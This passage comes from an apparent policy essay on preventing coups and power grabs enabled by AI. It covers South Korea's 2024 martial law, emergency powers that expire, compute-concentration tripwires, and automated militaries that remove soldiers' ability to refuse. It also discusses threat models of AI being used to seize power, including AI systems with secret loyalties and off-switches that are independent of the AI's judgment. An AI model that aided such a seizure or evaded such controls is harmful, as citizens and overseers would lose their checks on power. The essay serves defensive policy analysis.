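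*Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2014) offers better evidence that outside pressure matters after a coup. It shows that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while competitive elections followed most later ones. The countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold elections, so pressure is a plausible cause. But such pressure may not work on a government leading the world in AI, because it is unlikely to need aid and its neighbours can't threaten it as ECOWAS threatened the Gambia.

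### South Korea, December 2024

A domestic rule doesn't need foreign leverage. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members demands it. Former dictators had used martial law to crush their opponents, and the 1987 constitution kept the Assembly's power to end it.

On the night of 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in peacetime. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly, had cut his budget in committee and had filed 22 impeachment motions against officials. The timetable below is based on *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* by Yoomin Won, a law professor in Seoul, and the details about helicopters come from Won's later column, *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025).

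| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:28 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television. About 1,900 police then block the Assembly, and some lawmakers climb the walls. |
| 10:46 p.m. | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses to let army helicopters cross Seoul, the first of three refusals. |
| After 11:25 p.m. | The new martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's. |
| 11:40 p.m. | The first helicopters arrive. More than 200 soldiers enter the grounds around midnight. |
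| 12:45 a.m. | Soldiers get into the building through broken windows. Staff hold them off with barricades and fire extinguishers. |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present vote to lift martial law. Soldiers soon begin to leave. |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will comply. The cabinet lifts martial law three minutes later. |

The rule gave lawmakers one action to take, a vote, and defined its effect in advance. Before the vote, a soldier who doubted his orders had to judge for himself whether martial law was legal. Afterwards, he could point to the constitution and expect others to do the same, which is how a publicly known limit helps people resist together. The Assembly could act without a court ruling or proof of Yoon's intentions, and it did so within two hours and 33 minutes. Removing him from office required proof and took another four months.

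But the rule worked only if enough lawmakers could get into the chamber. The resolution needed 151 votes, so it would have failed if the troops had kept out 40 more lawmakers. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told commanders to break down the doors and drag people out because there was no quorum yet. In its verdict, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the court said the quick vote had been possible only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

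Colonel Kim's refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes. Without that delay, soldiers might have been inside the building shortly after midnight, almost an hour before the vote. Won describes several other refusals. Seven legal officers at the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps said the orders were unlawful, and the corps sent no troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored Yoon's instruction, given by phone, to help arrest politicians.

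Some of the other accounts are in dispute, because officers facing prison have good reason to say that they acted slowly out of conscience. General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, told lawmakers that he had withheld live ammunition and told his soldiers not to drag anyone out (The Washington Times, 2024). He later testified that he withdrew his troops on his own judgment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gwak Jong-geun Challenges Yoon Following Hong Jang-won*. But in September 2026 a court found that he had taken a leading part in trying to stop the vote.

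Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became famous for telling reinforcements not to cross a bridge to the Assembly. One special prosecutor accepted that he had been passive or had refused his orders, and did not charge him, but a second indicted him in August 2026. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the second prosecutor alleges that Cho sent troops with batons towards the Assembly and did not promptly withdraw them when he was told to remove lawmakers.

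The German research institute GIGA (2025) concluded that significant parts of the deployed forces complied with unlawful orders, and that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. Ending martial law required both the soldiers' refusals and the lawmakers' constitutional right to vote to lift it. Without the vote, martial law would have stayed in force even if soldiers had remained passive, and lawmakers could not have used that right from detention. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the refusals as a check that could disappear if AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials.

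There had also been warnings, but nobody had agreed what to do about them. GIGA notes that Yoon filled key security posts with men from his old high school, and that from July 2024 opposition lawmakers publicly asked whether the appointments were preparation for martial law. Secret planning had begun in March. If the Assembly had needed to approve appointments to those posts, for instance, it could have acted on these suspicions five months before Yoon declared martial law.

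Yoon's opponents nearly failed at the next stage too. His party walked out of the first impeachment vote on 7 December, and a second motion passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than necessary. The Constitutional Court had only six of its nine judges at the time, and removal needed six votes, so a single dissent would have put Yoon back in office. Two acting presidents fought with the Assembly over the vacancies before the court reached eight judges and removed him unanimously on 4 April 2025. A president who had kept the court below six judges could have stopped the process.

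In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that, for the judges, the decisive act was sending the army to stop parliament from working. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, because doing so might make a president hesitate in a real emergency. An appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In a separate case, a seven-year sentence became final in July, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

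Five commanders received prison terms of nine to 18 years in September (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Choi (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, reports that the judges counted the lack of direct force at the scene in favour of one commander, Lee Jin-woo, who had told his troops to go unarmed. But they attributed that restraint to citizens' resistance and to the passivity of field officers and soldiers, and held that it did not remove his responsibility. These sentences should make future generals more afraid to obey such orders. Colonel Cho's indictment might affect lower-ranking officers differently. They could conclude that partly refusing will not protect them, and either refuse outright or make sure the coup succeeds.

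A rule that gives a president extra powers when a threat appears also gives the president a reason to create one. Yoon has also been tried on accusations of doing this. Prosecutors said he sent drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and use its reaction to justify martial law. Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to the balloons full of rubbish that North Korea had been sending south. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence for the flights to 23 years, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reported.

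Germany's Weimar constitution also let parliament cancel emergency measures, but with worse results. In July 1930 the Reichstag narrowly voted to revoke an emergency decree on the budget. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and reissued the measures a week later. South Korea's president has had no power to dissolve the National Assembly since 1987, so Yoon would have needed soldiers to do it.

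### Emergency powers that expire

Under the South Korean rule, martial law continues until enough lawmakers reach the chamber to end it, so a president benefits from keeping them out. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed the opposite default. The executive could act alone for a week or two at most, after which emergency powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them every two months. The first renewal would need a simple majority, the second 60 percent, the third 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

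If a 300-seat parliament used this system and counted absent members as votes against renewal, 61 members could end an emergency after six months. Soldiers who kept lawmakers out would therefore help end the president's emergency powers. Yoon's party had 108 seats, too few to win even the first renewal. But a quick seizure of power could succeed before the first vote, so a country would still need a way for parliament to end an emergency at once.

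The legal scholar David Cole objected that legislators seldom resist emergency measures that fall mainly on foreigners and minorities, and he put more trust in courts. Ackerman's answer is to require larger majorities in successive votes. A panicked parliament may vote for anything in the first week, but by the third or fourth vote a minority of legislators can regain the courage to resist.

Long emergencies seem dangerous. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of that difference may arise because leaders who already want more power declare more emergencies, or because wars and economic crises cause both emergencies and democratic erosion.

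Time limits often fail to end an emergency, usually for reasons that better drafting could address. South Africa's constitution has a shorter version of Ackerman's system, in which the first renewal needs a majority of all members and later ones need 60 percent. During the Covid-19 pandemic the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend special powers a month at a time, and it kept those powers for two years. Egypt's constitution limits an emergency to three months, with one renewal. From 2017 to 2021 the government avoided this limit by repeatedly letting an emergency lapse and soon declaring a new one. In the United States, emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

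Low attendance can also make a high threshold easy to meet. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, which parliament renewed six times before writing several of the powers into ordinary law. In one vote in February 2016, 212 deputies supported renewal and 31 opposed it. The supporters cast 87 percent of the votes, enough to meet Ackerman's highest threshold, but made up only 37 percent of the 577 deputies.

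El Salvador is a harder case because no drafting error explains what happened. President Nayib Bukele's government declared an emergency in March 2022 after a wave of gang killings, and the legislature renewed it every month, more than forty times by the end of 2025. The murder rate fell sharply and the policy was popular. After the 2024 election, Bukele's party and its allies held 57 of 60 seats, or 95 percent, so they could have kept renewing the emergency even if each renewal had required an 80 percent vote. In July 2025 the same majority abolished limits on presidential re-election.

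## Can the concentration of computing power and AI capability serve as a warning sign?

The rules against coups respond to something that has already happened, such as soldiers entering a parliament. Defenders who want more time need signs that appear while someone is still gathering the means to seize power. Several of the signs Tom Davidson listed in his July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution concern concentration, including how widely the top AI companies share their best capabilities. If a company won't share them with the public, he would like it to share them with several trusted institutions, for instance by giving political parties access to its AI for planning strategy.

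Stead and Hobbs distinguish unequal access to AI models from unequal access to the hardware that runs them. They add that a lead can develop gradually, rapidly or instantly, as when someone hacks an AI system or takes it by force. A quarterly inspection could catch a gradual lead but not an instant one. Forethought divides exclusive access into concentration between AI projects and concentration within them. Five equally strong companies would look safe by the first measure even if only the chief executive and a few deputies at each company could use its best system.

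To turn any of these signs into a tripwire, drafters first have to decide what to measure.

### Owning, renting and controlling chips

Chips are the easiest thing to count. The research institute Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of that stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

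These owners rent out much of their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very few, barely appear in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chips by who uses them. The shares below assume that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, a rough figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

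| Developer | Use in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

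Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, while the five best-equipped developers used about 38 percent. If a law limited each developer to using 10 percent of the world total, nobody outside OpenAI or Google DeepMind could say whether either had crossed the limit. Estimates of DeepMind's share range from 6 to 16 percent, so inspectors would need the companies' own records.

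Control of chips can differ from both ownership and use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. SpaceX owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, but control in a crisis depends on whether SpaceX can end the lease or cut the power. Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may be unable to reassign those chips to its own research.

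The most useful quantity to measure for a tripwire is probably the computing power that an actor could redirect to its own purposes within about a week. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users. If it stopped serving users, it could roughly double its research capacity without acquiring more chips, and its share of all computing power owned and used would stay the same.

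### Where the chips come from and where they go

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Neither company can use chips it has already delivered. But anyone who could tell them whom to supply would soon decide who has computing power, because the stock of AI chips grows so fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old by December. At that pace, a company that holds 10 percent of the stock and receives 40 percent of the new chips will hold 30 percent of the stock a year later. A company's share of new deliveries therefore gives an earlier warning than its share of the stock.

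OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20 percent of the world's computing power. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects this because he thinks they will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and the new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Both projections assume that investors keep funding the growth.

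The location of AI chips shows which government could reach them. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Large sites are hard to hide, but inspecting only those would not be enough. The 60 or so largest hold roughly 27 percent of deployed capacity, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

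### Capability gaps and exclusive access

Chips matter because of the AI systems they make possible, and observers can compare those systems directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They also give a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 percent probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

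A tripwire based on how long one company stays clearly ahead would be more informative than one triggered by any clear lead, which would go off often because the lead changes hands. Legislators could set the threshold at, for example, nine months in which one company's best model is at least 95 percent likely to beat every rival's.

Published scores cover only models that outsiders can test. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Companies might also release fewer models to keep an advantage over competitors. Stix and colleagues can't say how large the gap between internal and released models is, because little about internal use is public. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months applied, a company that kept each model internal for six months would have systems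 able to handle tasks about three times as long as its public models could. Its published scores might then be similar to its rivals' even if its internal systems were far ahead.

To close this information gap, Stix and colleagues propose that companies describe a system's capabilities and safeguards to selected government agencies before using it internally. However, their proposal doesn't set a threshold at which anyone must act.

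Inspectors checking for exclusive access would learn more from counting the people who can switch off a model's safety restrictions or run a hundred thousand copies of it without a second person's approval than from counting users. OpenAI has around a billion users, but an ordinary subscriber can't do either. It would also help inspectors to know how many independent organisations have a system of similar strength. Davidson thinks even small differences in the number of people in control matter. He considers rule by ten people very bad but still better than rule by one, because ten people have to compromise and are less likely all to be psychopaths.

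### What a concentration index can and cannot show

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results, so large companies count for much more than small ones. The index runs from near 0, for many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a single company.

Suppose five companies hold 30, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of a country's AI computing power, and ten others hold 1 percent each. The squares of these shares add up to 1,960 (900 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 10 × 1). The table shows how this sum changes in several invented situations.

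| What happens | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 30, 25, 15, 10, 10, ten of 1 | 1,960 |
| The two largest act as one | 55, 15, 10, 10, ten of 1 | 3,460 |
| After a crash, the largest buys a 10 percent holder and all the small ones | 50, 25, 15, 10 | 3,450 |
| The largest divides its chips among six subsidiaries | 25, 15, 10, 10, six of 5, ten of 1 | 1,210 |
| The government takes emergency command of the three largest | By owner: unchanged | 1,960 |
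| The same event, counted by who gives the orders | 70, 10, 10, ten of 1 | 5,110 |

An alliance between the two leading firms and a rescue of bankrupt firms would produce almost the same concentration figure, although the alliance is far more suspicious. Such a rescue is realistic, and Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals if the AI boom collapses. Dividing a firm into subsidiaries lowers the figure without changing who controls the resources, so the rule would have to add together everything under the same ultimate control.

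The most serious omission from an index of ownership is emergency command, because it could be the main step in an executive coup. A president who took control of every AI data centre in the United States might command nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power without changing the index. The index also leaves out who within each company can use the chips, and whether the AI running on them has a secret loyalty.

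The result also depends heavily on the total against which shares are measured. If the five developers in the earlier table are treated as the whole market, their index is about 2,220. If their shares are measured against all AI computing power in the world, they contribute only about 325 points. The larger figure is more useful for judging who can build the most capable systems, and the smaller one for judging who could outcompute everyone else. Lawmakers have to specify which measure applies, or a company's lawyers will use whichever gives the lower figure.

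### Triggers that already exist

Governments have already attached consequences to figures like these, though for other purposes.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows | What it was designed to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations to train a model | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Models capable of large-scale harm |
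| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | The developer reports its security measures and safety tests | Models useful for weapons or cyberattacks |
| The same order | A cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second | The owner reports its location and size | Places where someone could train such models |
| US merger guidelines (2023) | A merger that takes the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 | Officials presume harm to competition and may sue | Power over prices, quality and wages |

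Like Karnofsky's tripwire capabilities, the two training thresholds describe a model and not who controls it. They also become outdated as algorithms improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in about two years by one that takes 10²⁵.

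The American rule on large computing clusters came closest to a register of who holds computing power, but it required only a report. President Trump revoked the executive order containing the rule in January 2025.

The merger guidelines look most like a tripwire. In the invented example, an alliance of the two largest holders would raise the index by 1,500 points, fifteen times the increase that officials presume to be harmful. Companies must notify the government of large mergers and usually wait 30 days, so officials can act before the deal closes. But the rules do not apply to a company that grows by buying chips, and they were not meant to stop a president from taking command of a company.

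### How much does concentration prove?

The most obvious objection is that concentration is a normal result of commerce. Data centres are expensive, and successful companies buy more of them to run popular products. Suppose that 95 percent of people plotting a seizure have passed some line for computing power, but so have 60 percent of the harmless officials and companies under observation. If 2 percent of all cases are real attempts, passing the line raises the probability of an attempt to only about 3 percent. That is enough to justify a minor measure such as an inspection, but far too little to justify breaking up a company.

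But concentration says more about whether an attempt would succeed than about whether anyone is planning one. The simple rule for acting, p > C/(eL), assumed that an attempt always succeeds if nobody responds. If it succeeds only with probability s, the threshold becomes

p > C / (seL)

Concentration is most useful for deciding how seriously to take other signs. For a response that costs 5, with e at 0.5 and L at 100 as before, parliament should act once p exceeds 20 percent if an attempt would succeed half the time (s = 0.5). If an attempt would succeed one time in ten, the threshold is 100 percent, so parliament should never use that response. In the earlier example, an order to stop keeping activity logs raised p to about 25 percent. That order would justify the response against an actor with half the country's computing power, if that share made s 0.5, but not against a minor actor.

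Another objection is that hardware shares are misleading. Suppose a company has 15 percent of the chips and a secret method that needs only a quarter of the usual computation. Its chips can do as much as four times as many chips using the usual methods, so its effective share is 41 percent (60 units of computing power against everyone else's 85). Chip counts can also miss improvements in the hardware itself. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections. These errors are a reason to track capability and hardware together. Inspectors should investigate when a company's models improve much faster than would be expected from its chips.

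Spreading AI more widely also has dangers. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. So a tripwire for concentration should not force a company to publish its best model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests distributing data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Giving rival companies, courts and opposition parties supervised access would also weaken a monopoly, without giving every criminal the same tools.

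### Inspection or a stronger response

A growing share of chips, a long lead on benchmarks or a higher concentration index should lead to closer inspection but no stronger response, because each has many innocent causes and an inspection does little harm. Inspectors could ask how much computing power a company can redirect, what its unreleased models can do and how many people can use them without restrictions.

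A company's share of the world's computing power also changes slowly enough to serve as a warning sign. If the company's computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share grows by about 24 percent in nine months. A legislature that needed nine months to act and wanted to do so before the share reached 40 percent could set its threshold at 32 percent. AI capability can grow several times over in the same period, so a capability threshold needs a much wider margin.

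A stronger response is justified only when a change removes other people's ability to resist. One example is a company cutting off customers and outside testers from its best system while its own leaders keep using it. The company could have an innocent reason, such as safety problems, so the rule might require the leaders to stop using the system too, or to let an independent body supervise them. Another example is a deal that puts the two largest holders under one command. A court could suspend such a deal until inspectors had reported.

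Emergency orders need a separate tripwire. Davidson distinguishes between a government that sets broad limits on what AI systems may do and one that can direct them. An order that forbids every AI system to help design weapons doesn't give the president power to direct the systems, but an order that lets the president instruct them does. The second kind of order could lapse within days unless the legislature approved it. The tripwire would be the transfer of command, whatever share of the chips it covered, because nobody would have time to measure the share first.

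## When does the automation of armies and police become a warning sign?

The automation of armies and police becomes a warning sign when it lets one person direct enough force to seize power without relying on anyone who might refuse. Until now, a president who ordered a takeover of every data centre in the country would have needed armed people to enforce the order, and they could have refused, stalled or warned others.

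### Why coups depend on officers

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* explains coups as contests over expectations. Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. He found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers or ordinary soldiers, because a general can call the other commanders to a meeting and present the coup as settled, while a sergeant has to capture a radio station to create the same impression.

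Changing what commanders expect of each other can also defeat a coup. In February 1981 Spanish civil guards stormed parliament, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and backed the constitution. Wavering commanders now knew which side the others were likely to take, and the coup collapsed within a day. A broadcast like that would make no difference to robots that take orders from only one person.

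Many rulers protect themselves from the army by building rival forces, such as presidential guards and militarised police. Erica De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). Coup attempts failed more often where a rival force existed, because plotters could not count on everyone to join the side that seemed likely to win. But rival forces did not seem to deter attempts, and creating a new one made an attempt more likely in the following year, because army officers resented losing money and status. Rival forces also made coups more likely to turn into civil wars.

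A rival force protects the ruler, who may be the one threatening the constitution. A presidential guard of robots could stop the generals from seizing power and then help the president seize it.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a plotter needs fifty commanders to carry out an unlawful order, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If automation reduces the number of commanders to five, that chance rises to about 77 percent.

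Real refusals are not independent, because commanders hear the same cover story, have trained at the same academies and watch one another. Suppose the cover story has a 90 percent chance of being convincing. Each commander has a 1 percent chance of refusing if it is convincing and a 41 percent chance if it isn't. Each commander's overall chance of refusing is still 5 percent, but the chance that none of the fifty refuses is now 54 percent.

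The table shows the chance that nobody refuses. The last column assumes that copies of one AI system all respond to an order the same way.

| Number of commanders | Independent refusals | Shared cover story | Copies of one AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 54% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% |

Fifty robots running the same software are thus closer to one commander than to fifty.

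A shared cause also means that more commanders refuse when refusals happen. If the cover story fails, about twenty of the fifty commanders refuse together. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit discussed a planned assault on the Russian parliament building and refused to take part. Other units also held back, and the assault never took place.

One refusal may achieve little. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in. Suppose each commander independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and a plot fails only if at least a tenth of them refuse. Five commanders would stop it about 23 percent of the time, because one refusal would be enough. Fifty would stop it about 10 percent of the time, because five would have to refuse. Having many commanders therefore helps most when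 the plotter can't replace those who refuse, or when one of them can expose the plot.

### Remote control and autonomy

Someone flies a remotely piloted drone from a distance and decides when it fires, so that person can still refuse. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, its main policy on these weapons, distinguishes three categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains:

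- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human operator has selected. Some guided missiles work this way.
- An operator can watch a human-supervised weapon and stop its attacks.
- A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human intervention after activation.

These categories describe the human role in choosing targets, but a coup depends more on how many people it needs. One officer who selects a target for each of a thousand semi-autonomous drones has replaced many people who might have refused, even though a human chose every target.

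According to Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, remotely operated drones are now essential to warfare, and armies already use autonomous targeting in loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking. Large coordinated swarms are less advanced. In March 2026 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, invited companies to demonstrate swarms that could find and attack targets without human help, even with poor communications. In its *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), the CDAO required each demonstration to use at least four small drones at once, and acknowledged that the United States lacked both the inventory and the doctrine to use cheap robots in large coordinated numbers. Swarms could advance quickly, since the programme aims to have successful ones ready for military units within 90 days.

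Police forces have used armed robots under remote control. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb disposal robot. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. At the US border with Mexico, autonomous towers detect and track people, but human agents decide how to respond.

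Together, the two kinds of machine do part of a police force's work, though neither could replace one. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and governs only the Defense Department, so a tripwire that counted only the weapons the directive covers would miss a president who built up a robot force in the interior ministry.

### What to measure

In their Forethought paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules for most of the features that matter. The table pairs these rules with thresholds that are only illustrative.

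| Indicator | Proposed rule | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Force one person can direct | Nobody directs enough for a coup | One official can send more than 5 percent of armed robots into action alone |
| Approval of orders | Orders pass through the normal hierarchy or need several approvals | A large operation needs fewer than three approvals, or the leader can dismiss every approver |
| Use at home | Possibly no firing on citizens | Any armed autonomous system operates in a city without the legislature's consent |
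| Suppliers | Several providers, using AI from different developers | One developer's AI runs more than a third of the robots |
| Shutdown | A hard-coded off-switch under human control | A test fails, or control of the switch changes hands |

Forethought offers two ways to divide command. In one, junior officers each control a small group of weapons, and a general can command a large number only through those officers. In the other, weapons act together as a large group, but several people must approve their orders, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones.

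The first design is weak if a coup needs only a tenth of the force. If fifty officers command equal groups, a plotter needs just five and can pick the most loyal. The second design gives every approver a veto over any large operation, so the plotter can't avoid those likely to refuse. But if there are three approvers and each refuses 5 percent of the time, the chance that nobody refuses is still 86 percent. Adding approvers whom the leader did not appoint and cannot dismiss, such as a judge or an opposition legislator, would help. Getting their approval would take time, but delay matters less for an operation in the capital than for defence against incoming missiles.

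A ban on domestic use is the easiest rule for the public to check, because anyone can see an armed robot in the street. Forethought tentatively suggests such a ban, with exceptions for foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. A ruler could exploit the first exception by calling protesters foreign agents. A ban only on firing would be too narrow, because drones hovering outside parliament might keep lawmakers away without a shot. Restricting where armed robots may operate would be safer. A later Forethought article suggests geofencing, which uses a weapon's location to stop it working in certain areas.

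Using multiple suppliers reduces the risk that one secret loyalty controls the whole army. The paper adds that the suppliers must not all rely on AI from the same developer. But if a tenth of the force could win while the rest did nothing, limiting each developer to a third would not be enough. Keeping each one below a tenth would take at least eleven developers, more than most countries could find. With fewer, dividing the force among developers protects the state only if the other developers' systems would resist a coup or quickly alert people who could.

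The off-switch must not depend on the AI's own judgment, so Forethought wants it hard-coded. An independent court or a legislative committee would be a better choice to control it than the president or the supplier, perhaps with a rule that several members must agree. A switch controlled by the president would give no protection against the president, and giving control to the supplier would let a company disarm the state.

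Forethought also recommends judging robots and factories by what they could do, whatever their official purpose. Otherwise, a company could, without triggering a warning, own a hundred thousand warehouse robots that it could arm within days.

### American rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service notes that a person can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A general who decided to use autonomous weapons in a coup would therefore still be exercising human judgment.

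Several proposed laws address the danger that a machine will kill people by mistake or by its own choice, but they too would fail to stop a coup leader who personally authorised the killing. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) introduced in March would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), members of both parties backed another bill in July to put human oversight requirements into law.

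The directive is also easy to change because it is only department policy. The government could rescind it at any time, as the later Forethought article notes. Congress has made changes more visible by requiring the defence secretary to report them within 30 days and to send it an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Another law, included in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, requires the secretary to give notice of a waiver within 30 days, explaining the reason for it, the weapon it covers and how long it should last.

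As tripwires, these laws specify an indicator and an observer, but no threshold or response. The notice deadline is also far too long for a sudden seizure. A president could waive the review of a robot force on Monday and use the force that weekend, before Congress was entitled to notice.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires AI systems to operate lawfully and tells agencies to buy AI from several vendors, which fits one of Forethought's rules. But it says no company may be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and it does not give that power to anyone else outside the executive.

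Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability now rests with the military chain of command rather than external regulators. This arrangement protects against a rogue officer or contractor, but much less against danger from the top of the chain.

The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 goes further than existing law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the review process into law, require ways for operators to intervene or stop a weapon, and make the department keep records of how weapons select targets. The House version is sparser, and the Arms Control Association was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would reach final passage. Requiring operator control would help against malfunctions, but a coup leader could choose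 the operators.

### A single command for drones

The Pentagon is bringing its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should start operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

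The new command is weak evidence of a planned seizure, because scattered programmes are a good reason to reorganise and the Senate committee's draft also called for a robotics command. The risk depends mostly on whether the new commander will be able to send armed drones into action or will mainly buy them, train their operators and hand them to other commanders. Hegseth said each service would set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Those commands could preserve some separate lines of authority or give the headquarters a direct line into every service.

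The new command needs authorisation from Congress, so legislators can set limits before the drones arrive. They could, for example, cap the share of armed drones that the commander may direct and require a separate vote for any domestic operation. They may not have long, because the memo that Vincent obtained sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for consulting Congress about the command's powers. Under the memo, if legislation does not follow, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If the secretary transferred operational command this way, it would be a stronger warning sign than the creation of the headquarters.

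### The case for automation

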